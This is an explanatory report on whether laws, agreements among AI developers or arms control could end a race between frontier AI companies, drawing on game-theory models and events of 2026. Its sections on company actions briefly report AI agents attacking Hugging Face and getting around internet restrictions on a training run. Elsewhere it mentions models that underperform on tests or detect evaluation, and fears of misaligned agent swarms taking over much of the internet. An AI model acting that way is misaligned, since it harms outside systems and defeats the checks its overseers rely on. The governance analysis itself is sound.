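# Whether legislation or negotiated arms control could resolve a race between AI developers

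## Who is racing, and what would resolve the race?

In a race between AI developers, each developer gains by reaching a more capable system first, and can get there sooner by taking less care, for example by running fewer tests before a release, accepting weaker security, or spending less time finding out why a model misbehaved. The rivals that matter most are the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are about ten, almost all in the United States and China.

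Several AI company leaders say the race is dangerous. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a one-in-four chance of AI's future going very badly, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In September 2026, he and the leaders of three rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Their wanting to slow down does not mean they can do it together. The companies could agree among themselves, a government could order all of them to slow down, or governments could negotiate limits with each other, but each route has its own difficulties.

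David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, opposes slowing down, arguing that it would only let adversaries catch up. AP describes Trump as hostile to anything that might hinder an industry he thinks is critical for global competition. Qian, by contrast, doubts the race itself, arguing in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American fear of losing to China has more to do with psychology than with measured capability.

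### The developers and the distance between them

Most of the companies in the table below sell access to closed models, which customers use over the internet but can't download. Others publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run them. The strongest of these open-weight models are Chinese.

| Developer | Country | One of its 2026 models | Weights |
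|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | Closed |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | Closed |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open |
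| Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.3 | Open |

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* adds two large Chinese technology companies, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives one measure of how close the developers are. The research organisation Epoch AI produces it by combining the results of many tests into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead had changed hands 17 times since an Anthropic model overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model kept first place for about seven weeks.

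That tally counts models, and some of the 17 changes were between models from the same company, so a company's lead can last longer than seven weeks. The index is also too coarse to rank the leaders with confidence. In the table that Epoch AI published with its count, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out seven weeks later, has 161.0, each with an uncertainty range of about 158 to 170. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI shared the top spot, with Google closer to them than at any time since February.

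November was even busier, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all releasing new flagship models within ten days, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max during the same period. A tally in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), lists 44 major models in 2026 from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined, 12 of them in the six weeks to 18 November. The managers of a leading developer know that it would probably lose its lead if it paused for two months while the others continued.

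The followers matter too, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published it. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimate that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, up from three in their organisation's October 2025 measurement. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, has made a newer estimate, reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). For each open-weight model, he searches back from the day its weights were released to find the closed model that had already scored as well, and counts the days between the two releases. The lag is two to six months for most models. It is smallest on release day and grows until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days at release and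 93 days by 3 December.

Other measures give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites estimates that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to American chips and find it harder to train their models on the output of American models. Three to four months is a fair estimate of the lag in general ability at the end of 2026, but a cautious planner would treat it as the low end.

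### One government or none

Talk of "the AI race" tends to conflate two contests. The five American developers compete under one government. Congress could pass a statute that binds all five at once, and a company that broke it would face regulators and courts it could escape only by leaving the country. The United States and China have no government above them. If either breaks a promise to the other, the injured side can complain, retaliate or walk away, but it cannot appeal to anyone for a ruling that the other must obey.

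The choice of remedy depends on which race is meant. An American statute might end the race between OpenAI and Anthropic without affecting Moonshot in China. A treaty with Beijing could cover Moonshot, but it would be an odd way to end a race between two companies in San Francisco. The international race may also limit what a domestic remedy can achieve. Amodei argued in his September essay that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts at about six to seven months.

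### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of a race. In both, two developers, A and B, choose separately whether to show restraint or to race. Each pair of numbers gives A's outcome first and B's second, and a higher number is a better outcome. The numbers are illustrative, and at first only their ranking matters.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested partners, each of whom can shorten his own sentence by testifying against the other.

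| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, so it does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, and they end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Better information would not help them, because A would race even if it knew for certain that B would restrain.

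The stag hunt comes from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag if they all keep their posts, though any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Swapping two payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the 3 for joint restraint and the 4 for racing alone, turns it into a stag hunt.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

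Now A's best choice depends on B. If B restrains, A prefers restraint (4 against 3), and if B races, A prefers to race (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither developer gains by switching alone, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Suppose A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so restraint is better for A when *p* is above one half. A needs more confidence in B if it has more to lose by restraining alone. If that outcome is worth −4 instead of 0, for example because A would go bankrupt or lose a war, the threshold rises to five sixths.

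The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs. If every breach is caught, a penalty of more than 1 for racing is enough in this example, because it makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. If the authority catches only one breach in four, the penalty must exceed 4, which is more than the whole value of winning alone. Rivals that expect to meet many times can partly enforce restraint themselves by threatening to retaliate. In the stag hunt, each side already wants the good outcome and lacks only assurance that the other will also hold back, so inspections, open records or a credible public commitment may be enough without penalties.

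Whether the developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether a company would rather win a reckless race alone than share a careful one. That preference depends on how much it would gain by being first and how badly it would be hurt by a disaster it caused. An executive who believes that a careless winner may wreck the world, himself included, has stag-hunt preferences, while one who thinks the danger is remote or will fall on other people has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma. Public statements are weak evidence of which game it is, because in both tables A does better when B restrains, whatever A itself means to do. A developer that intends to race therefore has the same reason as a sincere one to praise restraint in public, and the September endorsements fit both games.

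### Three remedies and a test

A pacing agreement is a promise among developers to limit how fast they raise the capability of their models. A promise to hold finished models back for longer testing is different because, as ChinaTalk points out, it does not slow the growth of capability. Only the companies that sign a pacing agreement can enforce it, through whatever damage they can do to a violator's business or reputation.

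A law binds every developer in a government's jurisdiction, whether or not the developer agrees. It can supply the penalty needed to resolve the prisoner's dilemma, so a company that obeys has less need to trust its competitors.

In arms control, states negotiate limits on what each builds or uses, usually with some way to check compliance. Private companies build the AI models, so a state that signed an arms-control agreement on AI would need national laws to impose the limits on its own developers.

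Two difficulties recur in all of these. The first is the commitment problem, in which both sides would like a deal but one of them will later have reason to break it. Suppose two developers agree to hold their models at today's level for a year, and both mean it. In the fifth month, one of them discovers a training method that would put it half a year ahead, so it now gains more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. Its rival could foresee this possibility from the start, and so might never have signed. The second difficulty is verification, or checking that the other party keeps its promise. Solving one does not solve the other. With perfect inspection, the rival would learn of the breach, but the breach could still be profitable. A ruinous fine would not help if nobody detected the training run.

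A remedy therefore resolves the race if each rival does better by restraint than by racing, if each can see that the others are keeping to it, and if no rival outside the arrangement can overtake those inside. The first condition can be met because the remedy changes the payoffs or because they already favoured restraint. The second is verification, which may be most of what the parties need in a stag hunt. Neither table includes the third, because both assume that A and B are the only players.

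For that third condition, the measures of closeness give a rough estimate of the time available. Suppose the outsiders are four months behind and keep their current speed. If the developers inside the arrangement stop completely, the outsiders catch up in four months. If the insiders continue at half speed, it takes eight months, and at three quarters speed, sixteen. But the outsiders may not keep their speed, because they learn a good deal from the leaders and would have less to learn if the leaders slowed down.

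## Why do rivals cut corners, and does their number matter?

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt assume two equally able developers, each of whom either takes care or doesn't. In reality there are more than two developers, they differ in ability, and each can take a little less care without abandoning it. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models all three features, and later papers on AI races still cite it.

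In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and computing power, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk depends only on the winner's safety level, which is the probability that its AI works as intended. If that level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hits everyone.

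A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The variable *e* is enmity. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

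### The lead sets the safety level

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a lead of Δ. If the leader picks safety level *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up the lead by taking less care. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. It would therefore rather lose when

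(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader picks the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to undercut it, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the second team would undercut it, because it would get almost 0.3 by undercutting and only 0.25 by losing. So even the most capable team cuts corners when the second team is close enough to threaten it.

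More teams usually mean a smaller lead. Suppose each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The *n* capabilities divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps, all with the same average length, so the expected lead is 1/(*n* + 1). When enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, and the probability of disaster is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), which is 67% with two teams, 83% with five and 91% with ten. Halving enmity lowers the risk to 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

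The race leaves all the teams worse off. Under the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each of two teams with an enmity of 1 has an expected payoff of 1/6, compared with 1/2 if both took full precautions. With five teams, the expected payoff is 1/30, compared with 1/5. A windfall clause is a promise by AI companies to share any extraordinary profits. In this model, it would work by lowering enmity, since the losers would gain something from a rival's success.

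In this model, the number of teams matters only if it changes the leader's lead over second place. The leader responds only to the team right behind it, so a newcomer far below the top changes nothing, but one that lands between first and second place makes the race more dangerous. Closing the tenth-ranked developer would therefore do nothing for safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. In late October 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of Epoch AI's index with Google close behind, so a merger of the two would still leave the new company with a small lead over Google.

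### What the teams know about each other

The formula changes if teams know less. A team that knows only its own capability *x* picks a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risks. Teams that don't know even their own capability all pick *µ*/(*en*), again up to 1. The highest possible capability, *µ*, measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest, but when *µ* is 5, it helps only a fifth as much.

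The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | *µ* = 1, *e* = 1: two teams | five teams | *µ* = 5, *e* = 0.5: two teams | five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Extra teams lower the risk in one of these cases, where ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only a weak team takes risks, and it wins only if all the others are weak too, which happens less often with five teams than with two. When no team knows any team's ability, including its own, extra teams don't raise the risk as long as *µ* is at least *en*. With the numbers on the right of the table, that holds for up to ten teams.

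Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information is dangerous, because the risk is always at least as high when teams know every capability as when they know none. That result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. If a small advantage only slightly improved a team's chances, cutting corners would gain it less, and rivals who discovered that they were far apart could feel less pressure to cut them, so openness could lower the risk on balance. AI developers are somewhere between the second and third rows of the table, because public tests show how good their released models are but not what they have developed internally.

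### Restraint as a repeated bargain

The teams in this model race only once, but companies that release a new AI system every few months compete repeatedly and can punish each other for breaking a promise. Suppose *n* equal rivals hold back and share a prize worth 1 in every period, so that each gets 1/*n*. If one of them cheats by speeding up, it takes the whole prize for *L* periods until the others detect it. Restraint then collapses and, in the harshest case, nobody earns anything afterwards.

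How much this threat deters a cheat depends on the discount factor *δ*, the value today of 1 received a period from now. A patient company has a *δ* close to 1. Keeping the bargain is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − *δ*) in total, and cheating is worth (1 − *δ*^*L*)/(1 − *δ*). Restraint holds if the first is at least as large as the second, which means that

*δ* ≥ (1 − 1/*n*)^(1/*L*).

| Number of rivals | Lowest *δ* if detection takes one period | Lowest *δ* if detection takes three periods |
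|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Cheating doubles a company's income when there are two rivals and multiplies it by five when there are five, so a larger group needs more patience. Slow detection also raises the patience needed. Two rivals who take three periods to catch a cheat need about as much patience as five who take one. These patience thresholds assume the harshest possible punishment. If each of the five could still earn 0.1 per period after the bargain collapsed, the threshold with one-period detection would rise from 0.80 to 0.89.

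A company should discount the future both out of impatience and for the chance that the contest will be over by then. If five companies would otherwise value the next period 0.98 times as much as the current one, and detection takes three periods, their restraint lasts only if the chance of the contest ending is below about 5% per period. For two companies, the limit is about 19%.

The bargain fails if cheating can end the contest. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, might turn a few months of secret work into a lead that nobody could close. The cheat would then keep the whole prize permanently, and the others would retaliate too late. However patient a developer was, a share of 1/*n* would be worth less to it than the whole, so only the danger of winning could deter it from cheating. This is the most severe form of the commitment problem, and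 it applies to two rivals as much as to ten.

### Whether a shared danger restrains anyone

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model that danger as a game between two companies. Each can develop at any speed up to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

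The outcome depends on the size of that risk. Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of development. If the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is below 0.5, the two companies can't keep to a safe pace permanently. If it is above 1, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between those values, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 0.9, and a leader that slows down for a while beside a rival that never does gets a payoff of 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it gets from racing at once, so it races.

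When the hazard is moderate, the threat of a renewed race can keep both companies to the safe pace, provided neither can hide its newest model for too long. When the hazard is high enough, both keep to the safe pace however long a model stays hidden, because neither wants to be ahead. Monitoring may then be unnecessary, but only if the companies believe the danger is high.

Company leaders have said they are in that position. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard. In their second model, a company that stops can't restart, and its rival immediately sees that it has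 stopped. The last company still developing will stop when the risk of going on outweighs the extra profit. The company before it can foresee that if it stops, the last one will stop too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier company, however many there are.

Extra rivals don't break this chain, though they can lengthen the race. In one of the paper's examples, two companies that split a market according to their relative technology stop when the hazard reaches 0.8. Extending the formula to five equal companies raises that to 1.1, because each starts with a smaller share and has more to take from the others. The chain does break if companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A company that stops may fall behind for months before its rivals respond, and Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which nobody ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens if each company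 thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the risk of a disaster gives no player a reason to wait, however terrible the disaster would be. In the paper's game, a player loses the same amount in a disaster whoever causes it, so the loss cancels out when the player compares moving first with letting a rival move first. This is also true with more than two players.

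The two results differ over whether one developer's restraint changes the total danger. A developer that stops makes itself somewhat safer if its rivals stop in response, but only gives up the prize if someone else will build the dangerous system anyway. The same question arises between states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which the harm from losing control of a superintelligence can exceed the benefit of winning, and shows how this could favour a pause if one state's restraint leads its rivals to stop.

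*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed. Above a critical market size, they build AGI even though doing so has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her school's news service, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

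### How much difference the number makes

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of additional developers. Each lab in his model decides how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys all of the labs. A lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only its own share of the added danger.

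Gan calculates that a lab would demand a 5.0% reduction in hazard before accepting one more month of delay when there are two labs, 8.3% when there are three and 10.6% when there are four. Under a single rule for the three labs, chosen to maximise their joint value, a 0.25% reduction would be enough to justify the extra month, because no lab loses its place when all are delayed equally.

| Who sets the pace | Months to the most advanced AI in the model | Probability of catastrophe |
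|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 | 81% |
| One common rule | 69 | 6% |

The fifth lab adds nothing because four labs already put 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that three labs spend half their computing power on research. The direction of the results is therefore more trustworthy than the exact figures, which are not forecasts. When he assumes instead that every additional lab brings its own danger, individual labs sometimes slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five labs.

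The number of labs also affects how the others respond when one slows down alone. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita's model, a company that credibly commits to more caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize. After a small slowdown by one of *N* labs, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold is 3 with three labs and 15 with five, so the others are much more likely to follow one lab's slowdown when there are two labs than when there are five.

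Complete openness would remove the contest in this model. If every lab published each discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real open-weight releases don't have this effect because they come months late and leave out much of the research behind them. Foreign rivals can also read them.

### When caution costs too much, and who abandons it

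Speed is dangerous in all these models, but caution also has drawbacks. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and colleagues consider players who can follow or ignore safety precautions and tend to copy whichever choice earns more. Unsafe players develop faster, but they risk a disaster that would harm only themselves.

A simplified version of their game, which leaves out the cost of precautions and any sales during development, shows when regulation would help. Two careful players split a prize and get 0.5 each. If ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, two careless players get 0.75 each over the same time, provided they escape disaster. When the risk of disaster is below one third, the careless pair still does better on average, so a rule requiring full precautions would leave both players worse off. Above one third, both would gain from being careful. But in a population where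 half the players are careless, carelessness still pays better until the risk reaches 78%, because a careless player beats a careful one to the whole prize. A rule therefore helps when the risk is between one third and 78%, since players would otherwise tend to become careless even though they would all do better being careful. Above 78%, being careful pays better even without a rule.

The range in which regulation does harm would be narrower if disasters also hurt bystanders, as they do in the other models. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) presents a later version of the game, in which others may find out about a player's carelessness and refuse to use its products. This makes carelessness less tempting even without a regulator.

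The rival who is behind may feel the most pressure to take risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. The danger comes from a capable laggard facing a very hostile rival. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose that the leader share other discoveries with such a laggard in return for a promise to leave the dangerous technology alone. They find that when being first is worth a great deal, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

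People in a laboratory behave similarly. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they fell behind and after an opponent had chosen it, and less likely when they were ahead. Their general appetite for risk explained their choices less well than these circumstances did. These patterns fit a race in which each careless move provokes another, but they come from exploratory analyses of a simple game, so they are weak evidence about how a company's board would behave.

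### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's own rules for the safeguards that more capable models require. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to Armstrong's model of a race, in which a leader can take only as much care as its lead allows.

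Later in the year, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some of their work without waiting for anyone else. In July, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

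OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around the internet restrictions on a training run. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company would pause other training, testing and operation of its most capable models where these involved tools. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

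On a strict reading of Armstrong's model, companies this close together should have taken almost no care, so the pauses are evidence against it. But most of the pauses sacrificed little. Two weeks is short compared with the seven weeks that the median leading model stays in first place, and each company stopped only part of its work. Each company also bore part of the danger itself. A developer whose agents break into other companies' computers can expect investigations, lawsuits and nervous customers, and these don't cancel out as a shared catastrophe does in *Strategic Preemption*. They work more like the chance of being found out in the later version of Han's game.

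OpenAI's September pause is harder to explain this way, because it was broader and the company risked losing ground to Anthropic and Google. Even so, OpenAI released a new flagship model in November, within ten days of both rivals. A stronger test would be a pause long enough for a company to lose its place in the race, over a danger mainly to other people.

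## Could the developers agree among themselves to slow down?

A developer that would lose its place by pausing alone might pause if its rivals stopped at the same time. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause for a while if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, as Felstead recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). This fits the stag hunt, a game in which each side holds back if it trusts the other to. But every developer could make the same offer and keep its word without any of them slowing down, because none would have promised to go first. To slow down together, they would have to agree on a date and terms.

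### From a letter to an accord

In late July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI researchers were among those who signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed, went further and said that survival depended on a coordinated slowdown (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

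On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI systems had begun to accelerate the development of their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on safety.

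Amodei's plan has three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and left the other two steps to negotiation. Amodei said that pacing didn't mean halting training, which makes his plan milder than the pause Anthropic had discussed in June.

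Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of the plan, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman promised evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive of new controls. The White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but it stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected in public, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

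On 29 September, Meta and Nvidia, both critics of regulation, joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's company in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised internal controls on their models and, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), partnerships with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The fact that Meta and Nvidia signed suggests that the Accord commits them to little they would resist.

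The companies did not agree on dates until December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Meeting these deadlines would not prevent a company from releasing a more capable model every month.

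Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), and the body is modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. The talks began before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The remaining details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch the body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. 李 lists four likely tasks, none of which is slowing development: supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents,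 accrediting auditors, and spelling out how companies should carry out promises they have already made.

In November, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, also signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. They committed to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

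### What an agreement would have to specify

Anthropic's own conditions for a credible pause, which Felstead quotes from the company's June essay, are much stricter than any of this. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also need to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The table compares these conditions, and two others that follow from them, with what the developers had announced by early December 2026.

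| Term | What the parties would have to settle | What they had announced |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Which developers, in which countries | Six American companies in the Accord; ten companies in the Paris call, without Google or Meta |
| Limit | What each may not do, or may do only slowly | No common limit |
| Trigger | The event that starts the limit | Each company's own policy |
| Release | The event that ends it | Each company's own policy |
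| Judge | Who decides disputed cases | Nobody; a standards body is planned |
| Checks | Who inspects, and what they may see | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, on different terms |
| Penalty | What a violator loses | Reputation |

The limit is the hardest term of an agreement to write. Holland & Knight, a law firm, identifies three things that Amodei's second step might restrict: the computing power used in training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A cap on computing power is the easiest of these to express as a number, but models trained under it would keep improving if better methods got more out of the same chips. A limit on AI-assisted research would address the acceleration that worries Amodei most, but enforcing it would require knowing how much of a company's research its own models were doing, which a rival can't see from outside.

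The parties could instead set capability checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into computer systems at some agreed rate, its developer would have to obtain specified safety certificates before training or releasing anything stronger. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing similarly, in terms of when developers reach a specified level of capability. Checkpoints don't restrict harmless progress, but they depend on reliable tests. A developer could tune a model to do badly on a test, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

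Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have worked out how a pause could start and end. As Felstead describes their scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Everyone then investigates the danger, and work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

This gives companies less reason to hide a failure, since a company that reports one doesn't have to stop alone, but it also creates new disputes. A company in third place might welcome a failure that forced the leaders to pause, while the leaders would have reason to argue that their own models weren't similar enough to count. Whichever company fixed the problem first would want to restart while the others were still working on it. An interested party can't settle these disputes fairly, so the scheme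 depends on a judge that all the companies accept in advance.

### Evaluators as inspectors

Only the first of Amodei's steps has begun. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

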